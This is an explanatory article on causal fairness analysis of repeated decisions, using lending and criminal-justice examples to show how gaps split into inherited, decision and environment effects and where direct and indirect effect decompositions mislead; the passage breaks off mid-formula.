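# Causal fairness analysis in sequential decision-making: separating the effects of the environment, the decisions and inherited differences

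## Why repeated decisions need a different fairness analysis

Causal fairness analysis of sequential decisions is a branch of research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers study banks, hospitals and public agencies that make repeated decisions about people, and try to work out why one group ends up better off than another. They use tools from causal inference, a set of methods for identifying what causes what, and from reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the results of its earlier actions.

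Most fairness research began with an easier case, in which a model scores a fixed set of people once and someone checks whether approvals or errors fall evenly across race or sex. Repeated decisions need a different analysis because each decision changes the people who come back for the next one. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so a lending rule that looks even-handed in its first year can leave the groups further apart in its tenth.

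### A lender, step by step

Suppose a bank decides every year whether to lend to applicants from two groups. Group membership is the sensitive attribute Z, with z1 for the advantaged group and z0 for the disadvantaged one. The state S describes an applicant, or a whole group, at a given step, and in this example it is a credit score. The bank uses the score to make a decision A, which is to lend or not. Over the year, the borrower receives some benefit, the reward R, and ends up with a new score, the next state S′. The bank's policy is the rule that turns scores into loans, such as lending to anyone above 620.

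This is a Markov decision process. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard specification: a set of states, a set of decisions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state, a reward R(s, a), a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" stands for the assumption that next year's score depends on this year's score and decision, and not on how the applicant came to have that score. The return adds up the present and future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

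G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in each of three years comes to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1.

Whose benefit R should count depends on the aim. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) counts the bank's profit, which makes sense for training a lender. A comparison of how two groups of borrowers fare has to count the borrowers' benefit instead.

Each group has its own process, with the same possible scores and decisions as the others, but the probabilities and rewards may differ. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) models lending so that the rise in score after a repaid loan may depend on the borrower's group. Mechanisms like this, which the bank does not control, are the environment dynamics. The usual set-up assumes that these dynamics stay the same over time. This is a real restriction because, as Palit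 and colleagues point out, a group that the bank keeps rejecting will gradually stop applying, so the bank's policy changes the environment.

### What the one-shot rules missed

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that a fairness rule can backfire. It models a profit-maximising bank under one of two common rules. Demographic parity requires equal lending rates in both groups, while equal opportunity requires equal rates only among the people who would repay. The paper then examines how each group's average credit score changes one step later.

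In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. One of the simulated banks loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is four fifths. A loan is therefore expected to help the borrower but lose the bank money when the chance is between two thirds and four fifths, and to hurt both when it is below two thirds.

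An invented population shows how the trouble arises. As in the data Liu and colleagues used, z0 is 18% of applicants and z1 is 82%. Of every 100 people in z0, 30 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 20 have a 0.7 chance and 50 have a 0.4 chance. In z1, 80 have a 0.9 chance and 20 a 0.4 chance. The most profitable policy under each rule then works out like this:

| Rule | Loans per 100 in z0 | Loans per 100 in z1 | Change in z0's average score | Change in z1's average score |
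|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 30 | 80 | +15.75 | +42 |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | about 60 | +17.25 | about +31 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | 80 | −0.75 | +42 |

Demographic parity is meant to protect the small group, but under it the bank would rather over-lend to that group than turn away good customers in the large one. Thirty of the loans to z0 go to people who are more likely to default than repay, and the group's average score falls over the year.

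Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times its profit on a default, demographic parity lowered the expected average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking did not. When the bank lost ten times its profit, none of the three rules lowered it. They also proved that neither fairness rule is always better, because in some populations equal opportunity lowers the average score and demographic parity raises it. Their model makes a cautious bank look better in one respect, since it assumes that a refusal leaves a score unchanged. The harm from refusals therefore appears only as a widening gap, like the one between +15.75 and +42 in the first row.

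D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending problem from one step to many in a 2020 simulation study, *Fairness Is Not Static*. According to Srinivasan's (2020) account of the results in *ML-fairness-gym*, a bank constrained by equal opportunity over-lent to the disadvantaged group and, over many steps, left a wider gap in credit scores than a profit-maximising bank did. The disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Whether it was better or worse off depends on whether one counts scores or loans, and the simulation results don't establish which measure to use.

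The study also shows that equal opportunity in every year does not guarantee equal opportunity over the whole period. Say the bank satisfies equal opportunity each year, approving 50% of creditworthy applicants from each group in a bad year and 90% in a good one. If z0 has 300 creditworthy applicants in the bad year and 100 in the good one, 240 of its 400 get loans, or 60%. If z1 has 100 in the bad year and 300 in the good one, 320 of its 400 get loans, or 80%.

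Fairness rules designed for a single decision still fall short in later, more realistic simulations. In the lending simulator of Palit and colleagues, where people who expect rejection apply less, a bank under equal opportunity met its target early and then behaved much like a pure profit-seeker. Under this rule, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan. A bank required to narrow the difference in wealth closed the gap and kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. These figures depend on how the simulator's designers chose to model people's responses, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) presents a model in which a very small advantage for one group can keep the groups apart permanently. Even without such an advantage, chance alone keeps pulling the groups apart for a while after they become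 equal.

### Three things one might want to equalise

Liu and colleagues prove their theorems under the assumption that people with the same score have the same chance of success, whatever their group. They relaxed this for the real data, where repayment at a given score did differ by race. Without that assumption, it is unclear what a fair lender should equalise. The literature on long-term fairness has three main candidates.

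Equal decisions means that the lender gives both groups the same decisions regardless of Z. Equal states means that the lender brings the groups to the same condition, such as the same average score. Equal returns means that the groups get the same long-run benefit.

These can disagree even in a two-year toy version of the bank. Each group has a credit level S, and each year the bank gives it A units of credit. The year's reward is S + A. Next year's level is S + A − 1, so one unit of credit keeps a group at its level and two units raise it by one. Group z1 starts at level 3 and gets one unit a year, so its rewards are 4 and 4, and its return is 7.6 at γ = 0.9. Group z0 starts at level 2. In the even environment, the equations are the same for both groups. In the biased one, z0 receives one point less reward each year for the same level and credit, perhaps because its members pay more for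 what they buy with the loan.

| Environment | Criterion the bank follows | Credit to z0 in years 1 and 2 | z0's level in year 2 | z0's return (z1's is 7.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Equal decisions | 1, 1 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Even | Equal states | 2, 1 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Biased | Equal decisions | 1, 1 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Biased | Equal states | 2, 1 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Biased | Equal returns | 3, 1 | 4 | 7.6 |

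In the even environment the conflict is temporary. One extra unit of credit brings z0 up to level 3, and from the second year on the bank can treat the groups identically and see them do equally well. In the biased environment it never goes away. Equal decisions leave z0 far behind, equal states still leave it a point short every year, and equal returns require the bank to favour z0 until its level is higher than z1's. A policy of that last kind, which treats the disadvantaged group more favourably in order to close a gap, is a compensatory policy. (The toy flatters compensation, since extra credit always helps in it. The borrowers with a 0.4 chance of repaying would disagree.)

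So the criteria conflict more in some environments than in others, and a bank that tracks only its own approval rates cannot tell which environment it is in.

### Diagrams, interventions and counterfactuals

To find where a gap comes from, we need to specify what affects what. A causal diagram does this with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. For one year at the bank, the score S has an arrow to the decision A, and both have arrows to the reward R and the next score S′. Group membership may have arrows to all four. It affects S if the groups arrive with different scores, and A if the bank takes membership into account. It affects R or S′ directly if the same loan at the same score turns out differently for the two groups.

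The arrows represent equations that determine each variable's value from its direct causes and a background term U, which covers everything nobody recorded. Deng and colleagues note in their survey that one can always rewrite a Markov decision process in this form without adding constraints. However, data alone are generally not enough to find the right equations.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets the rest of the system run, which is different from selecting the cases where the variable already had that value. Among z0 in the invented population above, the profit-only bank approves 30 people in 100, and 27 of them (90%) repay. If the bank were made to approve all 100, only 61 would repay, so the 90% rate is badly misleading as an estimate of the effect of lending more widely. In symbols, P(repay | A = loan) is 0.9, whereas P(repay | do(A = loan)) is 0.61, where "do" marks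 the intervention.

A counterfactual goes back to something that has already happened and asks how it would have gone otherwise. Say a borrower with a score of 640 took a loan and repaid it, and her score is now 705. For borrowers who repay, let the equation be S′ = S + 75 + U with a loan and S′ = S + U without one. The computation has three steps:

1. Work out the background term from what happened. Here 705 = 640 + 75 + U, so U = −10.
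2. Change the decision to "no loan".
3. Run the equation again with the same U, which gives 630.

Nobody will ever observe that 630. The loan happened, and the figure is only as good as the equation.

In fairness research, the variable to switch is usually Z, the sensitive attribute. Counterfactual fairness concerns how the system would have treated the same individual if that attribute were different. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to sequential decisions. The framework in the following sections uses averages over groups instead. In both cases the switch is hypothetical, since a bank can change who gets a loan but can't change an applicant's race.

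### Three sources for the same gap

If we know only the rewards in the toy bank example, which are 4 and 4 for z1 and 3 and 3 for z0 (a difference in return of 1.9), at least three histories fit. z0 may have started a level lower, with everything after that the same for both groups. Both groups may have started at level 3, but the bank gave z0 no credit in the first year. Or both may have started at level 3 and received the same credit, but the environment took a point off z0's reward every year. The remedy and the party responsible are different in each case.

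These are the three sources of disparity: differences the groups inherited, decisions that treat them differently, and an environment that responds to them differently. In the toy example, they would be easy to separate if levels and credit were also recorded. Real data are harder because all three tend to operate at once, and because an unfair refusal this year affects next year's score. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that purely statistical definitions of fairness can't distinguish the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data.

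The three-way separation comes from *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper by the four researchers who wrote the survey. In their view, earlier fairness criteria for repeated decisions mostly compared the groups' observed states, decisions or rewards. Such comparisons can show that the groups differ, but not whether the lender or the environment made them differ. The paper adds a condition on the environment's mechanisms, called dynamics fairness, which holds when Z has no direct influence on the reward or the next state once the current state and decision are fixed. To the best of the researchers' knowledge, it is the first fairness notion of its kind.

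When the condition holds, only inherited differences and the decisions can cause a gap. Deng and colleagues estimate the inherited differences from the observed difference between the groups' current states, which they say is easy to measure. If that difference is also zero, the whole gap comes from the decisions.

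## Choices to make before measuring anything

Before looking at any data, an analyst has to decide whose benefit counts as the reward, which year the analysis starts, which institutions belong to the environment, and what it means to "set" group membership to another value. These choices can change the size of the gap calculated from the same records, or change who is considered responsible for it even when its size stays the same.

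### Whose benefit the reward counts

Deng and colleagues call the difference in expected return between the groups the well-being gap, a name that fits only if the reward measures well-being. In Lending, one of their two simulations, each group has a distribution over five credit scores, and a program acting as the bank sets a loan threshold for each group. The reward from a group is the bank's profit, calculated as the interest on the group's loans minus the cost of its defaults. The well-being gap in Lending is therefore the difference between the bank's profit from group z1 and its profit from group z0, and a policy that closes the gap makes the two groups equally profitable.

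Profit and welfare can diverge considerably, as the invented population in the previous section shows. Suppose the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and that the change in average credit score roughly measures what the borrowers gain.

| Rule | Profit per 100 people in z0 | Profit per 100 people in z1 | Gap in profit | Gap in score gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 15 | 40 | 25 | about 26 |
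| Equal opportunity | 5 | about 30 | about 25 | about 14 |

Moving from the profit-only rule to equal opportunity nearly halves the gap between the borrowers, but an analyst who measures profit would report no change.

The bank could also close the profit gap by overcharging z0. Under the profit-only rule, 27 of every 100 people in z0 repay a loan and 3 default. If the bank raised the interest on z0's loans from 1 to about 1.93 and the same people repaid, its profit from z0 would rise to 40. This would reduce the "well-being gap" to zero but leave z0's borrowers poorer.

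The reward in the other simulation, Allocation, combines the interests of two parties. An agency sends resources to two sites to deal with incidents such as rat infestations, and a site's reward is minus the number of missed incidents, minus the cost of the resources. The residents suffer the missed incidents, while the agency bears the cost. If a unit of resources costs 1, a site with two missed incidents and three units of resources has the same reward, −5, as a site with five missed incidents and no resources.

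The distinction matters outside lending too. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that values each admission by the student's chance of graduating, plus a bonus for diversity. A college might reasonably want this, but it doesn't account for the chance that a rejected applicant may graduate somewhere else. Suppose one applicant has a 0.9 chance of graduating if admitted and 0.85 if rejected, while another has chances of 0.7 and 0.3. Leaving the bonus aside, the college prefers the first applicant, even though admission raises that applicant's chance of graduating by only 0.05, compared with 0.4 for the second.

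Welfare can also be measured as a ratio instead of a sum of rewards. According to Deng and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2023) use the ratio of a group's total supply to its total demand over the whole period. For a bank, this could be the share of all creditworthy applicants who got a loan, like the 60% and 80% in the earlier example of a good year and a bad one. Unlike a return, this ratio doesn't break down into yearly amounts, so an analyst who uses it has to give up the year-by-year accounting.

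### When the clock starts

Suppose the two groups have equal states in year 0 and the bank treats them alike throughout, but the environment lowers z0's state by 0.1 a year relative to z1's. By year 10 the gap is 1.0. How much of this z0 "inherited" depends on when the analysis begins:

| Start of the analysis | Inherited gap | Gap the environment has added by year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
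| Year 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Year 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Every row is correct. An analyst who starts in year 0 will attribute the whole gap to the environment, while one who starts in year 5 will find that half of it already existed. If a new law had stopped the damage in year 5, the later analyst would find a fair environment and a group that happened to start behind.

An audit can miss the effect of the bank's own conduct in the same way. If the 0.1 a year came from unfair refusals, an audit starting in year 5 would count the effect of five years of the bank's decisions as an inherited difference in z0.

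Deng and colleagues measure inherited differences at each step from the states at that step, so any effect the bank or the environment had last year counts as inherited this year. This is harmless when analyzing a single step, but misleading if someone quotes the inherited share as though it dated from before the bank was involved.

No starting date avoids the problem. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes how an officer spots someone, stops them and arrests them, and then a prosecutor decides whether to charge them. A researcher can measure discrimination from any of these points onward. The "total" effect for a researcher who starts at the stop is only a later-stage effect for one who starts when the officer first spots the person. The officer may already have been patrolling the neighbourhood because of its racial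 composition. Even birth is not a natural starting point, since the race of a child's parents matters too. Gaebler and colleagues decline to rank the starting points because each captures a different part of the process.

The start date should therefore depend on the question. A bank checking its own record should start with its first dealings with the people involved, while a legislator asking why z0 is poorer should start much earlier. Starting where the database starts is also a choice, even if the analyst doesn't intend it as one. If the records go back far enough, repeating the analysis from two or three dates will show how much of the inherited difference is recent.

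### Where the decision-maker ends and the environment begins

Much of what counts as environment is other people's decisions. In the biased toy environment, z0 loses a point each year. Suppose this happens because shops charge higher prices. The loss is then an effect of the environment in an audit of the bank, but an effect of the decisions in an audit of the shops.

The choice of decision-maker can determine whether decisions account for all of a gap or none of it. Suppose police officers stop 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people who have behaved alike. They arrest 200 of the Black people and 100 of the white people, and a prosecutor charges half of those arrested in each group. Suppose also that the two sets of cases are equally strong. Of the people stopped, 10% of the Black people and 5% of the white people face charges. If the prosecutor is the decision-maker, her decisions contribute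 nothing to the gap, because she charges the same share of cases in both groups. If the decision-maker is the criminal justice system, its decisions account for all five percentage points.

Gaebler and colleagues deliberately draw the narrow boundary. They want to estimate discrimination by a prosecutor even where the police have already discriminated, and they show that this is possible if the researcher can account for everything relevant that the prosecutor saw. They acknowledge that the officer's report may be discriminatory and that criminal records reflect discrimination over a long period, but their measure excludes both kinds of discrimination.

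This works for a single pass through the system. But when the same people come back, the earlier charges on their record make another arrest more likely. The police can then show that they treat people with equal records equally, and the prosecutor can show the same for people with equal files. Neither audit finds unequal treatment, yet the gap persists, because each institution treats the other's past decisions as part of the circumstances.

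The analyst must also choose which of the decision-maker's actions to count as decisions. The only decision in Lending is the loan threshold. Suppose a real bank uses one threshold for everybody but charges borrowers in z0 an interest payment of 15 and borrowers in z1 a payment of 10 on otherwise identical loans. If the records contain only approvals, borrowers in z0 end up 5 worse off than borrowers in z1 with the same score and the same recorded decision. An analyst would see a violation of dynamics fairness and conclude that the environment is unfair. If the records include the interest payment as part of the decision, the analyst would attribute the difference to the bank instead. A bank facing an audit therefore has a reason to leave actions such as setting interest out of its recorded decisions.

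### What it means to change the group

The well-being gap is the expected change in return if group membership were set to z1 instead of z0. Deng and colleagues concede in a footnote that manipulating someone's identity is generally infeasible, but say researchers can still estimate the effect under appropriate structural assumptions. Treating group membership as a treatment is common. In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, a commentary on educational testing, Suk (2026) also does this and asks how a person would have performed as a member of another group.

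The oldest objection to treating race and gender as causes is the statistician Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that the maxim excludes them because nobody can meaningfully assign them to a person. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, and others answer that something can be a cause even if we cannot change it, just as the moon causes the tides although nobody can remove it.

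Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a harder objection, which would hold even if a switch were possible. They challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram is a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others. Without modularity, an effect cannot be split into direct and indirect parts.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. In the usual diagram, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission, so a researcher can measure the direct effect of sex by holding the department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that a social pattern in which men go into mathematics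 is part of what sex is as a social status. They compare sex to religion. It makes little sense to hold belief in the resurrection fixed and look for the separate effect of Catholicism, because that belief helps to make Catholicism what it is, even if individual Catholics doubt it. A trait with no social meaning, such as attached earlobes, would be separate in this way, but turning people down for it would be merely irrational or unkind.

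In the bank example, the argument applies to the direct effect, which switches Z to z1 while leaving the state as it would be under z0. If the state includes income, wealth and neighbourhood, and being in z0 partly means having less wealth and living in certain places, then the comparison describes a group that is neither z0 nor z1. Repeated decisions make this problem worse. If a lending policy equalised wealth and scores, it would on this view change what membership means, so the Z that the analyst switches in year 10 would not be the Z of year 1. The assumption that the dynamics stay the same over time would also fail.

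Whatever race turns out to be, z0 still loses a point in the biased toy environment, because that loss is a fact about the rewards. The objection casts doubt on describing the loss as the effect of membership alone, and on any claim that the line between direct and indirect effects separates discrimination from everything else. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already argued that calling an action "discrimination" both describes and evaluates it, so nobody can establish discrimination from a causal estimate without also saying what the categories are and what fair treatment of them requires.

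Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts that a racial category can include the traits that go with it, but argues that race can still have causal effects. Real or presumed descent determines who counts as Black or white, so a white arrestee from a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still white. Researchers can therefore study how a decision-maker responds to people of different races with all other traits equal, or with those traits distributed as they are within each race. Both are causal effects, and the choice between them has to be made on substantive grounds.

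The choice can decide the result. Say a prosecutor charges 60% of arrestees from a heavily policed district and 40% of those from elsewhere, whatever their race, and that 80% of Black arrestees and 20% of white arrestees come from that district. The all-else-equal effect of race is zero. The within-race effect is 56% − 44%, or 12 percentage points. Leavitt found a similar divergence in an experiment in which Hispanic voters evaluated recordings of political candidates. They showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when language was equal, and a clear one when language varied as it does among real candidates. (What a researcher holds equal also settles who counts as equally qualified, which matters a good deal in studies of real populations.)

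Leavitt assumes that the response to one case does not depend on the others. Repeated decisions violate this assumption, because a bank's refusal this year is in the applicant's file next year. An analyst could still apply the method to a single year by taking the file as given, but adding up the yearly results would not give the effect of membership on the return, because the files partly result from earlier responses to race.

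### Changing the perceived group

The most common reply to the manipulation problem is that a researcher can change the race a decision-maker perceives, rather than the applicant's race, by changing the name on the applicant's file. Audit studies do this by sending employers similar applications under different names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes them as a widely accepted gold standard for detecting discrimination, and notes that US law and fairness criteria for algorithms invoke the same causal idea.

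Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend their objection to cover this reply. They argue that seeing someone as Black or white changes how one sees the rest of the situation. In one study they cite, people were more likely to regard a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. Other studies found that typically Black names prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches, where an observer sees a woman casting a spell with a wand if he perceives her as a witch, but moving a branch and talking to herself if he perceives her as an ordinary woman. A researcher who changes the name on a file must decide whether the beliefs the name prompts are part of perceived race or a distortion to remove. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think tests of discrimination are still possible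 but depend on a view about what treatment is just.

The perception reply is still useful for a single decision, because it specifies an experiment that someone could run. For example, we can ask what a loan officer would have done with another name on the file. In a process of many steps, the reply fits the arrow from Z to the decision better than the arrows from Z to the reward and the next state. What happens to the borrower over the following year depends on how employers, landlords and shops each perceive them, and also on things that don't require anyone's perception, such as whether relatives can help out in a bad month.

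Repeated decisions are also a problem, because each one adds another perception to set. Gaebler and colleagues handle two stages by treating the officer's and the prosecutor's perceptions as separate treatments, and they define a total effect by setting both to the same race. With ten yearly decisions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of perceived membership, and the perception stays the same throughout in only two of them. Even those two are hard to compare if one bank makes all the decisions, since a loan officer who has known a client for five years is unlikely to mistake her group in the sixth. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that cases with a single decider are often difficult for this reason. The experiment also excludes the inherited difference, because it existed before anyone at the bank perceived the client's group.

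### Leaving membership out of the causes

The alternative is to treat group membership only as a label, not as a cause. Yu and Elwert (2024) take this approach in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, where they start from the observed gap and examine how a treatment such as college graduation contributes to it. The bank could similarly ask how much the gap would shrink if it distributed loans differently. It can act on the answer, and nobody has to imagine a member of z0 as a member of z1.

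Their method handles one yes-or-no treatment and one outcome, but a sequence of loans is harder to analyze. Last year's loan affects this year's score, which affects this year's loan. An analyst who ignores this year's score will confuse the effect of the new loan with the reasons for granting it. Simply holding the score fixed, however, removes the part of the old loan's effect that acts through the score.

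The same idea can still help in interpreting Deng and colleagues' quantities. The lost point in the biased toy environment is the point z0 would receive if the environment applied z1's reward rule to it. Somebody could make that change, in prices or practices, without changing anyone's race. The decisions' share can be read similarly, with the bank applying its z1 policy to z0. The inherited difference then becomes a measured starting point, and the analyst gives up any claim that group membership caused it.

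## Measuring the gap and dividing it into direct and indirect effects

In symbols, Deng and colleagues define the well-being gap as the total effect of group membership on the return:

well-being gap = E[G(z1)] − E[G(z0)]

G(z1) is the return if Z were z1 and the scores, loans and rewards took the values that result. E is the average over the whole population, so both terms are averages over the same people, under two hypothetical values of Z.

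### Adding up the yearly gaps

The return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The well-being gap is therefore the discounted sum of the reward gaps at each step:

E[G(z1)] − E[G(z0)] = Σₖ γᵏ (E[Rₖ(z1)] − E[Rₖ(z0)])

When each group gets one unit of credit a year in the biased toy environment, z1 gets a reward of 4 in both years and z0 gets 2. The reward gap is 2 each year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gaps add up to 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, which equals the difference between z1's return of 7.6 and z0's return of 3.8.

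To explain the gap in returns, then, it is enough to explain the reward gap in each year.

### The natural direct and indirect effects

Group membership can affect a year's reward directly, or indirectly through the groups' levels and credit. To separate the two, Deng and colleagues use a mixed quantity from the theory of causal mediation:

R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))

This is the reward under z1's reward rule, with the state and decision at the values they would have under z0. It is a nested counterfactual because it depends on another counterfactual, the values S and A would take under z0. Nobody can observe it for real groups, but it is easy to compute in the toy example. Group z0 has level 2 and one unit of credit, so it would receive 3 under z1's rule instead of the 2 it actually gets.

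The natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) compare this quantity with the two ordinary ones:

NDE = E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))] − E[R(z0)]

NIE = E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))] − E[R(z1)]

Adding and subtracting the mixed term splits the reward gap:

E[R(z1)] − E[R(z0)]
= (E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))] − E[R(z0)]) + (E[R(z1)] − E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))])
= NDE − NIE

In the toy example the NDE is 3 − 2 = 1 and the NIE is 3 − 4 = −1, so the gap is 1 − (−1) = 2.

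The minus sign is there because the NIE runs in the opposite direction. The NDE starts from z0 and switches the reward rule to z1's. The NIE starts from z1 and switches the states and decisions back to z0's. If z0's are worse, this lowers the reward, so the NIE is negative, and subtracting it adds to the gap. A positive NIE means that z0's states and decisions are better on balance, which narrows the gap. All three cases occur in the biased environment, depending on how much credit the bank gives z0 in the first year:

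| Criterion the bank follows | Credit to z0 | NDE | NIE | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decisions | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Equal states | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal returns | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the observed gap is zero even though the environment still takes a point from z0 every year. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, simulated a more extreme case where the observed gap was below 0.01 while the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8 in size.

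The NDE on the reward also misses some of the environment's effect. Suppose both groups start at level 3 and get one unit of credit a year. The environment rewards them by the same rule but lowers z0 by one level each year. The reward gap is 0 in the first year, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. The NDE is zero in every year, so the whole gap counts as indirect, even though the environment caused all of it. A large indirect effect is therefore not by itself evidence against the bank, and an analyst has to split it further before assigning responsibility.

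### Why both effects need a time index

Deng and colleagues combine the yearly sum and the split into a single theorem, but they print it with the same two effects at every step:

well-being gap = Σₖ γᵏ (NDE(R) − NIE(R))

Read literally, nothing inside the brackets depends on k. The sum then collapses to one year's reward gap divided by 1 − γ, which is ten times that gap when γ = 0.9. The paper leaves out time subscripts elsewhere for brevity, and this could be more of the same. However, its proof gives a reason for leaving them out here, namely that the reward function does not change over time, and that reason is insufficient. Both effects are averages over the states and decisions the groups have in a particular year, and that mix can change under a fixed reward function. The theorem holds if the index stays in:

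well-being gap = Σₖ γᵏ (NDE(Rₖ) − NIE(Rₖ))

To see the difference, suppose the environment gives group z1 a reward of S + A, as before, but group z0 80% of that. Group z1 stays at level 3 with one unit of credit a year, so its reward is always 4. Group z0 starts at level 1, and the bank gives it two units a year until it reaches level 3.

| Year | z0's level | z0's credit | z0's reward | NDE | NIE | Reward gap |
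|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Over three years the well-being gap is 1.6 + 0.72 + 0.65 = 2.97, of which 1.97 is direct and 1.00 indirect. Using the effects computed in year 1 for all three years would give a gap of 4.34, with 1.63 direct and 2.71 indirect. This would overstate the total by almost half and make most of the gap appear indirect, when most of it is direct.

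The NDE rises from 0.6 to 0.8 even though the environment treats z0 the same way every year, because a 20% cut removes more from a larger amount. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a growing direct effect that the environment is becoming less fair.

The printed version works once each group's mix of states and decisions has stopped changing, but that condition is a poor fit for a lender whose policy is meant to change the groups' scores.

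### A worked example with a curved reward

The toy rewards are simple sums, which makes the split look more clear-cut than it usually is. Deng and colleagues illustrate it with a reward that is either 1 or 0, where the probability of a 1 is

L(w₀ + w₁z + w₂s + w₃a), with L(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

L is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0, steep in the middle and flat again near 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much membership, state and decision matter, and w₀ sets the starting point. Membership is 0 for z0 and 1 for z1. The state and decision are also very close to 0 for z0 and to 1 for z1, so three values of the curve are enough to compute everything. With w₀ = −2.5 they are:

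| | Other weights all 0.1 | Other weights all 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| z0's probability, L(w₀) | 0.0759 | 0.0759 |
| z1's rule with z0's state and decision, L(w₀ + w₁) | 0.0832 | 0.6225 |
| z1's probability, L(w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃) | 0.0998 | 0.9985 |
| Reward gap | 0.024 | 0.923 |
| Direct part (NDE) | 0.007 | 0.547 |
| Indirect part (−NIE) | 0.017 | 0.376 |
| Direct share of the gap | 31% | 59% |

Membership, state and decision have equal weights within each column, but the larger part is indirect when the weights are small and direct when they are large. With small weights, the sum inside L only moves from −2.5 to −2.2. The curve is almost straight over that distance, so each of the three contributes about a third, and two of the three are indirect. With large weights, the sum moves from −2.5 to 6.5. Switching membership comes first and takes the sum to 0.5, up much of the steep part of the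 curve. Switching the state and decision then moves the sum twice as far, but the probability is already 0.62 and can't rise above 1.

Much of the large direct effect comes from the order of the switches. If we switch the state and decision first, the probability rises from 0.076 to 0.971, and switching membership afterwards adds only 0.028, so the direct share of the same gap is 3%. This weakens Deng and colleagues' interpretation of the large direct effect as a sign that the environment is the main source of the inequality.

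Both calculations are correct, but they measure the effects of different reforms. Applying only z1's reward rule to z0 would close 0.547 of the gap, and giving z0 only the states and decisions of z1 would close 0.895. These add up to 1.44, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so we can't split the gap by starting from z0 both times. Measuring the NIE in reverse avoids the double counting. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the effects add up in linear models, so the problem doesn't arise there.

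Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) also note in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the split is not unique, and propose averaging the results from the two orders. In the logistic example, this gives a direct share of 33% with the small weights and 31% with the large ones, so the reversal disappears. The average is better for comparing two environments, but it doesn't give the result of any particular reform.

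The direct share also depends on the starting point, w₀, even though w₀ affects both groups equally. Changing w₀ from −2.5 to 0, with the other weights still at 3.0, raises the direct share in the original order from 59% to 91%. Because the percentage depends on the groups' position on the curve as well as how the environment treats them, it is an unreliable basis for dividing blame.

### Gaps that membership did not cause

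The well-being gap is a causal quantity. A bank can calculate the observed gap from its records, E[R | Z = z1] − E[R | Z = z0], which is the difference between the average rewards of the people who actually belong to each group. The two gaps differ if something else, called a confounder, affects both group membership and the reward. The part of the observed gap that the confounder produces is called the spurious part.

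Zhang and Bareinboim give an extreme example in which a company hires everyone with a high level of education and nobody else, in a society where education makes people less religious. In their simulation, the company hires all the non-believers and none of the believers, which is the largest possible gap. The causal effect of religious belief on hiring is still zero, because changing an applicant's beliefs would not change the decision.

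Their causal explanation formula divides the observed gap into three parts. For the bank, it is:

observed gap = DE − IE − SE

DE = E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0)) | z0] − E[R | z0]

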